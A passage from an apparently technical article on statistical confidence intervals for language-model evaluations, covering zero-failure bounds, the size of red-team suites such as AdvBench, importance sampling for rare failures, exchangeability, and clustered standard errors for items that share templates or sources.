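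### Simulations with small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals on simulated evaluations with independent items. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). For each of the 80,000 data sets, they computed the Wald interval (the title's "CLT" interval, after the central limit theorem), the percentile bootstrap interval with 10,000 resamples, and the Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals.

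The Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 items, the 95% Wald interval covered it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to nominal coverage at every sample size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

The simulation's design limits what this result shows about rare failures. A Bayesian interval's average coverage exactly matches the nominal level when rates are drawn from its own prior. The simulation drew rates from the uniform prior that the interval assumes, so good average coverage was guaranteed. When Bowyer and colleagues drew rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but this problem faded as the number of items grew.

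The other limitation is that uniform draws rarely produce extreme failure rates. Only about one in 100 simulated models would have had a failure rate below 1%, and the lowest failure rate tested separately was 5%. With 100 items and a true failure rate of 1%, the Wald interval's coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution, is 63%, far below the average of 92.5%. At that rate, the Wilson interval's coverage is 92% and the exact interval's is 98%.

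### No failures and the rule of three

When a model passes every item, the one-sided exact bound has a simple formula. The bound is the rate at which a run without failures would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, which the rule of three rounds to 3/n. For 1,000 items, the exact bound is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. The rule never understates the bound, because −ln(1 − p) is never smaller than p. After one, two or three failures, the corresponding one-sided bounds are about 4.7/n, 6.3/n and 7.8/n. The two-sided exact interval, which allows only 2.5% in each tail, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n after no failures.

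The rule covers one rate at a time. Suppose a tester checks each of 1,000 responses for ten kinds of harm and wants a bound that holds for every kind that never appeared. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard corrected bound for M categories as ln(M/0.05)/n. With ten categories, the bound rises from 0.30% to 0.53%. Colombi and colleagues warn against correcting only for the kinds that never appeared. If there were two, this would give a bound of 0.37%, but it would lose coverage because the tester used the data to choose those two categories. They also derive valid bounds that adjust to the observed counts and are usually tighter than the standard correction.

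Other methods can fail completely on the same kind of data. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between versions of a model. In some of these, most responses were identical, so their score differences were zero. They ran 2,000 repetitions of five conditions with known true differences, using 8 to 64 draws. When every difference in a sample was zero, the bootstrap interval and Student's t interval both shrank to [0, 0]. A bounded-range interval, which uses the largest and smallest possible scores, kept a positive width, as did an empirical Bernstein interval, which combines that range with the observed variance.

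Zhang and colleagues also show how to use the exact interval when scores are not binary. If two versions give identical responses in all 64 draws, the two-sided exact limit on the probability that their responses differ is 5.6%. A score difference can't exceed 9 points on their scale, so the average difference is at most 9 × 5.6%, or about 0.5 points. Lowering this bound to 0.05 points would take 663 draws, all with identical responses.

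Methods that assume only that scores fall within a known range apply more widely than the exact binomial bound, but they give wider intervals. After no failures in 1,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known of these methods, gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.9%, and a standard empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.86%. The exact bound of 0.30% is much tighter because it uses the fact that every score is 0 or 1. The more general methods are useful for graded scores, such as severity on a scale from 0 to 1.

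### What a clean red-team run establishes

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure bound to eight test suites used in safety evaluations. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest suite has 2,100 items, and passing all of them lowers the bound to 0.14%, or one in 701.

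A model that occasionally fails is also likely to produce a run with no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a 520-item suite shows no failures 59% of the time. Kaur calculates that reducing this chance to below 5% requires 299 items for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for the 1% rate, and none is large enough for 0.1%. The calculation takes the failure rates as given and treats items as independent, so it describes the size of the suites, not the quality of their prompts. Some of the suites also don't measure harmful responses. One tests needless refusals, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

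Clean runs can still be useful evidence under Kaur's conclusion. Passing all 520 items reduces the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single failure in 520 favours the 0.5% rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a single failure would change them more, in favour of 0.1%.

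Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than bounding one model's rate. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting that drop is 23%.

An exact interval also depends on what the tester counts as an item. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card does not give the number of such responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate an interval for the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

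### Importance sampling

Bounding a failure rate at 0.01% takes about 30,000 items without a failure. Importance sampling tries to reduce that number by deliberately drawing items on which failures are more common, and then giving each failure a smaller weight. If P(x) is the probability of item x in the population of interest and Q(x) its probability in the deliberate sample, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ f(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i),

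where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some probability to every item that can fail.

Suppose a model's overall failure rate is 0.1%, and all its failures come from an unusual 1% of prompts, on which it fails 10% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains one failure on average. If the tester instead draws half of the 1,000 from the unusual group, the sample contains about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate, and its standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.014 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 53 times as many prompts for the same precision.

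The gain depends heavily on knowing where the failures are. Suppose a fifth of them come from the other 99% of prompts, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. A failure on an ordinary prompt has a weight of 1.98, so these failures dominate the variance, and the gain drops from 53 to 2.4. About 90% of evaluations will contain no failures on ordinary prompts. Their estimates centre on 0.08%, and the tester cannot tell from the data that this is too low. Across all evaluations, a nominal 95% normal interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The tester can still get a guaranteed bound for the ordinary prompts, but finding no failures in 500 of them only shows that their failure rate is below about 0.6%.

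In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on school mathematics problems, not safety prompts. "Five nines" refers to 99.999% accuracy. They turned nine problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, giving about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three relatively small models. A model failed on a version if the majority vote over several of its answers was wrong.

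Their program used the cross-entropy method to learn where to sample. In each of ten rounds, it drew problem versions, recorded which ones failed, and raised the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in the failures. It then mixed the learned distribution with the original one so that no failure could receive an extremely large weight. The failures were often concentrated enough for this to work. On one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

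Importance sampling usually needed less than half as many problem versions as uniform sampling with exact intervals to produce an interval of the same width. The largest gain was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with majority votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, the gain on that template was only a factor of 1.06. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves those that recur on the same inputs, which importance sampling can target. On a template where Gemini's failures were spread out, there was almost no gain even with 16 answers.

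Kim and colleagues used normal intervals with nominal 99% coverage, and reported only estimates whose actual coverage was within one percentage point of that. They could check coverage because they had computed the true rates from a billion resampled results. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which settings to discard for poor coverage. Kim and colleagues also excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. They acknowledge that the method may be less effective for single responses, which are what users normally receive instead of a majority vote.

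In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the responses to a fixed prompt. They drew responses from a version of the model altered to be less safe and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and errors by the judge affect the estimate. It also estimates the failure rate for a single prompt rather than an overall rate, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a prompt's rate by several orders of magnitude.

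Importance sampling can still find zero failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, methods that search for failing inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. It proposes splitting the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplying their estimated probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in a failure. Both approaches improve the estimate, but neither has a guarantee like that of the exact interval.

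### Where subsampling still has a use

Some statistics, unlike a plain failure rate, have no exact interval. One is the F1 score of a harm classifier, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items it catches. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value too rarely, while Bayesian intervals based on the four counts of correct and incorrect decisions had coverage close to the nominal level. A Bayesian interval is therefore a better first choice than resampling when a statistic depends only on a few counts.

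Subsampling is more useful when the calculation includes a fitting step, such as training and testing a classifier by cross-validation on the same items. A simple set of counts can't describe such a procedure. In the cross-validation experiment by Ohlendorff and colleagues, the cheap subsampling interval had good coverage, while the bootstrap interval did not.

Each subsample still needs at least a few dozen of the rare events that determine the result. For example, suppose a tester sets a monitor's alarm threshold so that 1% of harmless items trigger it. Each subsample then needs 3,000 harmless items to produce 30 false alarms, so the full dataset needs 30,000 if each subsample is a tenth of the data, or 6,000 if each is half. With 1,000 harmless items and subsamples of 100, a typical subsample contains only one false alarm, and the threshold varies widely between subsamples.

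## Exchangeable items, independent items and the rate being estimated

All the intervals so far assume i.i.d. items. If something affects every item at once, such as a filter the provider switched on that day, the scores are no longer independent, and an interval can be far too narrow. If the items are independent but some are more likely to fail than others, the interval can be too wide. How serious either problem is depends on which failure rate the tester wants to estimate.

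### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Scores are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when the items are reordered. With three items, for example, a single failure must be equally likely to come first, second or third. Scores from i.i.d. items are exchangeable, but exchangeable scores need not be independent.

Shuffling makes any finite list exchangeable. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts in random order, and 10 of them always fail while the other 990 never do. Every arrangement of the ten failures is equally likely, so each position has a 1% chance of holding one. The scores are still dependent, because once ten failures have appeared, all the remaining prompts must pass. Exchangeability that comes from shuffling gives no information about prompts outside the list.

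A stronger condition, infinite exchangeability, requires an infinite sequence of items whose first n scores are exchangeable for every n. By de Finetti's theorem, any such sequence has a random distribution Θ such that, given Θ, the scores are i.i.d. with distribution Θ. When scores are 0 or 1, Θ is determined by a single number, the failure rate R. The sequence then behaves as if someone first drew R at random and then drew each score independently with failure probability R. The i.i.d. model is the special case in which R can take only one value.

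The theorem does not cover the shuffled list. A failure in one position of the list makes a failure in any other position slightly less likely, so the covariance between two scores is negative, which cannot happen in an infinitely exchangeable sequence.

### Why subsampling misses the shared part

Let p be the overall failure rate, which is the average of R over all the values it could have taken. Two different items have covariance Var(R), because R is the only thing that connects them. Adding up the variances and covariances of all n scores gives

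variance of p-hat = E[R(1 − R)]/n + Var(R),

where E stands for the average over R. The first term is the sampling variance, which comes from the particular items and shrinks as n grows. The second is the variance of the shared part. It does not contain n, so it is as large with a million items as with a hundred.

A subsampling interval uses only differences between subsample rates and the full-sample rate. Each difference is a weighted sum of the scores. The weight is 1/b − 1/n for the b items in the subsample and −1/n for the other n − b items, and the weights add up to zero:

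b × (1/b − 1/n) − (n − b)/n = 0.

Given R, every score has mean R, so the difference between the subsample rate and the full-sample rate has mean 0 whatever R is. Its variance is E[R(1 − R)] × (1/b − 1/n), which has no Var(R) term because a higher R raises both rates equally and the increase cancels in the difference.

*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the shared part cancels in every weighted sum of items whose weights add up to zero. It also proves that, if R varies at all, the shared part cancels only in such sums. The weights in p-hat add up to one, so its error around p contains the shared part in full.

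Other intervals have the same limitation. Given R, the scores are i.i.d. and have the same distribution as scores from an evaluation in which R was the only possible rate, so no analysis of one evaluation's scores can reveal Var(R). The subsampling theorem still applies with R in place of p, so the interval's coverage of R approaches 95%, but its coverage of p can be close to zero.

### A shared condition with two failure rates

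Suppose a provider runs a model behind one of two versions of a safety filter, each with probability 1/2. The model fails on 0.5% of prompts with the strict version and on 1.5% with the lenient one, so the overall failure rate is 1%. A tester who doesn't know about the filter runs all the prompts in one session, which uses the same version throughout.

With 10,000 prompts, the sampling part of the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points and the shared part is 0.5 points. The tester's interval typically extends 0.14 points either side of the estimate under the strict filter and 0.24 points under the lenient one. It contains 1% only if there are at least 83 failures under the strict filter, where 50 are expected, or at most 121 under the lenient one, where 150 are expected. The table gives the resulting coverage for the Wald interval, which the corrected subsampling interval closely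 matches when there are many failures.

| Items | Coverage of the rate under the filter in use | Coverage of the overall 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 95% | below 0.1% |

As the number of items grows, the interval narrows around the rate that applied during the test, either 0.5% or 1.5%. Coverage of that rate improves, but coverage of the overall rate falls toward zero. The scores are exchangeable in every row, so exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee coverage of the overall rate.

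### The MMLU analysis

Lin and colleagues derive a bound that includes both kinds of variation. For a score between 0 and 1 averaged over n items, it is

P(|p-hat − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2(1/(4n) + s²))),

where s² measures how widely the shared part varies. It is at least as large as Var(R) and has to come from a model or from other data. With s² = 0, the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for independent items.

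Lin and colleagues applied a version of this bound to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Six small open models answered every question, and their accuracy varied greatly by subject. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored between 39% and 95%. These differences were stable when the researchers repeatedly split each subject's questions into random halves. Within each broad domain, such as the humanities, the subject scores from the two halves correlated at 0.66 to 0.95 on average.

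Treating all questions as independent gave 95% margins of 0.7 to 0.8 points for the average subject score. Allowing for variation between subjects widened the margins to 3.3 to 5.3 points, four to seven times as much. Part of this increase comes from the bound used, which multiplies the standard deviation by 2.72 where a normal interval uses 1.96, and replaces variances with upper limits on them. The wider margin is relevant only to a tester who wants to generalise to other subjects like these 57.

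The 57 subjects can be used to estimate how much subjects differ, but not to detect a factor that affects all of them together. Lin and colleagues treat the four domains as fixed and note that a general ability factor would need its own variance term.

Estimating the full MMLU score from a random subset avoids the problem, because the error is the difference between a subsample mean and the full mean. For n items out of N, Lin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 95% the error is no more than

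√((N − n)/(2nN) × ln(2/0.05)).

With 5,000 of the 14,042 questions (36%), this is 1.54 percentage points. On the six models' actual answers, the error stayed within 1.11 points for 95% of random subsets, even for the worst model.

The same guarantee holds without assuming that the questions are exchangeable. Lin and colleagues cite an inequality that Serfling proved in 1974 for random draws without replacement from a fixed list, which also gives a bound of 1.54 points. It requires only that the tester choose the 5,000 questions at random. Both bounds are much too loose for rare failures because they allow for the largest possible variance. If the model failed on 1% of the 14,042 questions, the failure rate in a random 5,000 would usually be within about 0.2 points of the rate in the full set.

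The 1.54 points also apply only to the score on these 14,042 questions. *Pro-Active Inference*, a 2026 paper on choosing which items to test, separates two sources of uncertainty: only part of the list is tested, and the list is itself a sample. For a simple random subset of i.i.d. items, this is the split behind the finite-population correction, and the two parts add up to the variance of a plain sample of n items. A tester who wants the population rate therefore gains no precision from the subset being a large share of the list.

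### Independent items with unequal failure probabilities

Now suppose that nothing connects the items, but item i has its own failure probability p_i. If the tester reruns the same list, the estimand is the average of these probabilities, written p-bar. The number of failures has variance

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = n × p-bar × (1 − p-bar) − Σ (p_i − p-bar)².

The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is the sum of squared differences between the item rates and their average, so any difference between items makes the count vary less than a binomial count would.

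In the list with 10 prompts that always fail, p-bar is 1% and the binomial variance is 9.9. The squared differences sum to 10 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01², which is also 9.9. Subtracting this sum from the binomial variance leaves an actual variance of zero, and every rerun produces the same ten failures. The Wald interval still runs from 0.38% to 1.62%. A subsampling interval is also too wide, because subsamples contain different numbers of the ten failing prompts. Its width reflects the effect of changing the prompts, but the prompts stay the same when the tester reruns the list.

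The table compares this list with two others that have the same average rate. Coverage is for the list's own rate over repeated runs.

| 1,000 prompts averaging 1% | Standard deviation of the failure count | Wald coverage | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail 1% of the time | 3.1 | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| 20 fail half the time, the rest never | 2.2 | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 always fail, the rest never | 0 | 100% | 100% |

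If the tester instead draws a new list each time from a large population with the same mix of prompts, the mix varies by chance from list to list. This variation adds back exactly the variance that the formula subtracts. The failure count is then binomial in all three cases, as it is for any i.i.d. draws, so the coverage is the same as in the top row and the same interval is appropriate.

### The exact interval on a fixed list

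The coverage guarantee of the exact interval assumed a binomial count, but it mostly holds when the probabilities are unequal, because of a result Hoeffding (1956) proved in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. The result concerns any two whole numbers, one at or below the expected count and one at or above it. Among all lists with the same average rate, the count is least likely to fall between them when all the probabilities are equal.

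In the example, the exact interval contains 1% when the count is between 4 and 17, a range that includes the expected count of 10. Therefore, among all lists of probabilities averaging 1%, coverage is lowest when the probabilities are equal, at 97.6%.

Hoeffding's theorem does not guarantee coverage at very low rates, because it requires the expected count to lie within the range of counts for which the interval contains the true rate. If the expected count is 0.02, the exact interval contains the true rate only when there are no failures, so the range includes only zero and the theorem does not apply. Mattner and Tasto (2014) proved in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that the two-sided exact interval still keeps its guarantee for unequal probabilities at any nominal level of 50% or more.

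They also showed that the one-sided *lower* bound can fall short of its nominal coverage, contrary to several earlier papers, whose mistake they traced to an unclear remark by Hoeffding. In the worst case, one prompt fails about 5.1% of the time and the others never do. A single failure then puts the nominal 95% lower bound at or above the true average failure rate, so coverage drops to 94.9%, which hardly matters in practice.

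The upper bound, which a developer would use to show that a model is safe enough, needs adjustment only when all items but one have failed. It needs none after a run without failures, because the probability of such a run is the product of all the (1 − p_i), which can't exceed (1 − p-bar)^n. The rule of three therefore also holds for a fixed list of items with unequal failure probabilities.

### Two names for two rates

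*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two estimands benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The paper compares methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

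According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that publication, the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population of questions. The publication also tests regression models that estimate each question's difficulty. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

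Sometimes the right target is the failure rate on a fixed list of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. In safety testing, a developer might want to know whether an update has fixed a set of known jailbreaks. Wang argues, however, that for most evaluations the underlying ability matters more than the specific questions.

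### What repeated runs add

An interval for the fixed-list rate needs an estimate of the average of p_i(1 − p_i). A single run can't provide one, because it doesn't distinguish prompts that always fail from prompts that fail only occasionally. With two runs per prompt, half the share of prompts whose two results differ is an unbiased estimate. If 10 of 1,000 prompts give different results, the estimate is 0.005, and the standard error of the average over both runs is √(0.005/2,000), or 0.16 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 results as independent would give 0.22 percentage points at a failure rate of 1%. But if both runs give the same result on every prompt, the estimated standard error is zero, which is as misleading as the Wald interval after a run without failures.

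Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of error on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems and pooled each model's 495 results into one Wilson interval. *The Great Pretender* similarly pools five runs per jailbreak prompt. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on the fixed set. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so most of the repeat runs added little information about performance on new problems.

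Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets in which difficulty varied as much as it did for the model Qwen-Plus. The pooled interval contained the population rate 67% of the time and the fixed-set rate 100% of the time. An interval built for the fixed set contained the fixed-set rate 94% of the time but the population rate only 35% of the time. Checking an interval's coverage therefore requires choosing which rate to estimate, just as building the interval does. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a platform for testing models on mathematics, checks its intervals by simulating 1,000 new runs on unchanged questions, so its coverage results apply only to that fixed list.

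Rerunning the same prompts also can't replace adding new ones. For the median model, Zhou and colleagues estimate that unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for new problems by at most 14%. The gain depends on how random the answers are. Miller calculates that if question difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third and unlimited answers cut it by two thirds.

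Some properties of a fixed list remain uncertain even after many runs. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for quantities such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time. For the share that the model can *ever* solve, repeated runs give an informative lower bound, but the upper bound stays near 100% whenever some problems go unsolved. The same applies to the share of prompts that can ever produce a harmful response, because a prompt that passed every run may still have a small chance of failing.

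### Reruns, new prompts and new conditions

The two-filter example can be extended to show how one interval performs for several estimands. Suppose every prompt either always fails or never fails under a given filter. A tester runs each of 10,000 randomly drawn prompts once under whichever filter is in use and computes a Wald interval.

| Rate the tester wants to know | Coverage | Error in the interval |
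|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same filter | 100% | too wide |
| New prompts, same filter | 95% | about right |
| New prompts, filter drawn again at random | 47% | too narrow |
| Average over both filters | 0.4% | too narrow |

The new filter is the same as the old one half the time. The interval contains the new rate in 95% of those cases and almost never in the others, which gives 47% overall.

Rescaling the subsample differences can't correct the two lower rows, because the data come from only one version of the filter. A tester who knows about both versions can split the 10,000 prompts equally between them and average the two failure rates. The standard error of that average is 0.10 points, so the interval extends about 0.19 points either side of the estimate and covers the overall 1% rate close to 95% of the time. If the tester doesn't know which conditions will apply in deployment, or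 how often, the interval can describe only the condition tested.

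## Items that share a source

In the two-filter example, a hidden condition affected every item, and the tester could not detect it from the scores. In many evaluations, a condition affects only a group of items that share a source. A tester may insert 20 different harmful requests into each of 50 jailbreak templates, run an AI agent through each test scenario many times, or sample several responses to each prompt. The sources are then the templates, scenarios or prompts. If a template gets past the model's safety training with one request, it will probably work with others too, so 20 variants of it give less information about other templates than 20 separately written prompts would. But because such an evaluation contains many sources, the tester can see how much they differ and adjust the interval.

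### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has G sources with m items each, so n = G × m. The sources are independent draws from a larger population, every score has variance p(1 − p), and the scores of two items from the same source have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The n items contribute p(1 − p) each. Every item also shares its source with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). Items from different sources add nothing. Dividing the total by n² gives

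variance of p-hat = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It equals 1 when items from the same source are uncorrelated, and m when they always give the same result, so that each source counts as a single item. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

The correlation ρ between two items from the same source measures how much failure rates differ across sources. If R is the failure rate of a randomly drawn source, two items from that source have covariance Var(R), as in the two-filter example, so ρ = Var(R)/(p(1 − p)). Unlike in that example, each source has its own R, so the evaluation contains G draws of R instead of one.

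The table shows the effect for 50 templates with 20 variants each. Coverage is for an interval that treats the 1,000 items as independent, under the normal approximation.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 840 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 513 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 45% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 34% |

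Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance. Adding variants of each source can't reduce the variance below ρp(1 − p)/G, so a tester who needs a lower variance has to add sources.

### Miller's clustered standard error

The tester doesn't need to know ρ to get a valid standard error. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences, for questions that come in related groups. It starts with the standard error for independent items, SE_ind, and adds a term for items that share a source:

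SE² = SE_ind² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − p-hat)(s_j − p-hat).

Here s is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sum includes every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same source. If items from the same source tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. When all sources have m items, the whole expression simplifies to

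SE² = (1/n²) × Σ (k_c − m × p-hat)²,

where k_c is the number of failures in source c. The formula therefore compares each source's failures with the average number per source.

Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times as large as the unclustered one on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which both have several questions about each text. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. The MGSM ratio corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question.

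### Subsampling whole sources

Ordinary subsampling draws individual items regardless of source. For a plain failure rate, the width of the resulting interval depends only on the total number of failures, so the interval is equally wide whether the failures all came from one template or from a dozen.

To match the clustered standard error, the tester draws g of the G sources without replacement, keeps all their items, and uses g and G in place of b and n when rescaling. Miller gives similar advice for estimating variances from part of an evaluation, which is to draw clusters in their entirety. If r_c is the failure rate in source c and all sources are the same size, the rescaled variance is

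variance of the subsample rates × g/(G − g) = Σ (r_c − p-hat)² / (G(G − 1)).

This is Miller's variance times G/(G − 1) for any g the tester chooses. The subsampling theorem now requires the sources to be i.i.d. and numerous, so 1,000 items from ten templates count as a sample of ten.

The resulting interval applies to the failure rate over all templates of the kind the tester sampled, and it is too wide for the rate on these 50 templates alone.

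### Twelve failures in 50 templates

Suppose a model fails on 12 of the 1,000 items, so p-hat is 1.2%. If we treat the items as independent, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points no matter which items fail. The table compares two possible patterns of failure.

| Pattern of failures | Standard error from whole templates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in each of 12 templates | 0.31 points | 0.60% to 1.80% |
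| All 12 failures in one template | 1.20 points | −1.15% to 3.55% |

The average template has 0.24 failures. When 12 templates have one failure each, the squared differences from this average sum to 12 × 0.76² + 38 × 0.24² = 9.1. When one template has all 12 failures, the sum is 11.76² + 49 × 0.24² = 141.1. Miller's formula gives 0.30 and 1.19 points for these sums, and the factor 50/49 raises them to the values in the table.

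The spread-out failures give a standard error slightly below 0.34, but the estimate isn't necessarily more precise than one from independent items. Twelve failures among independent items would land in 12 different templates about 25% of the time, so the pattern is consistent with no correlation. The concentrated failures correspond to an estimated correlation of 0.59 and a design effect of about 12.

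When only one source has failures, the standard error from whole sources always equals the estimate itself, here 1.2 points. The data then contain a single event, and having few failing sources causes the same problems as having few failing items. If the tester draws subsamples of ten templates, 80% of them contain no failure, and the upper limit of the plain quantile interval is 1.2% × (1 + √(10/50)) = 1.74%. The lower quantile is above zero only if at least 14 of the 50 templates have failures, so it is still zero for the spread-out pattern, which has 12.

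If one of 50 templates has a failure among its 20 variants, the exact interval for the share of such templates runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. The failure rate p can't exceed that share, so 10.6% is also a valid upper limit for p. This limit is cautious because it allows for templates that fail on every variant. With failures in 12 templates, the same method gives an upper limit of 38%, which is too loose to be useful.

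Clustering also can't correct for failing sources that the evaluation never drew. Suppose 2% of templates fail on 60% of their variants and the rest never fail, so the true rate is 1.2%. An evaluation with 50 templates misses all the failing ones 36% of the time, and every interval based on the observed spread then shrinks to the single point zero. The Wald interval for independent items contains the true rate in about 39% of evaluations, and the clustered interval does in about 64%.

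The same applies to a run without failures. For 1,000 independent items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. If the items are instead 20 variants each of 50 templates, and all variants of a template always behave alike, the tester has in effect seen only 50 passes, and the bound is 5.8%.

### The same budget spread over fewer sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much coverage falls when an evaluation of fixed size uses fewer sources. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions with different details. A small mathematics model answered 20 versions of each of 250 templates, 64 times per version. Qiu then simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of four designs, which differed only in the number of templates. Every evaluation had 100 problems, 16 attempts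 per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels. Each evaluation estimated the score on the whole pool of problems. The template bootstrap draws whole templates with replacement.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, independent items | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
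| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The intervals for independent items were about 13.5 points wide in all designs, while the real variation more than tripled across them. Coverage exceeds 95% in the top row because each evaluation drew a large share of a limited pool, and the intervals did not include the finite-population correction.

The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. With that correlation, ten templates with ten variants each have a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

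The template bootstrap does much better, but its coverage still falls to 0.85 with ten templates. The failure is more severe in Qiu's other experiment, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and simulated evaluations with 40 tasks each. The correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04, so intervals that assume independent items still had coverage of 0.83 when all 40 tasks came from one repository. A bootstrap that resampled whole repositories had coverage of 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width, so the method designed for shared sources did worse than treating the tasks as independent.

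### Repairing the interval with pilot data

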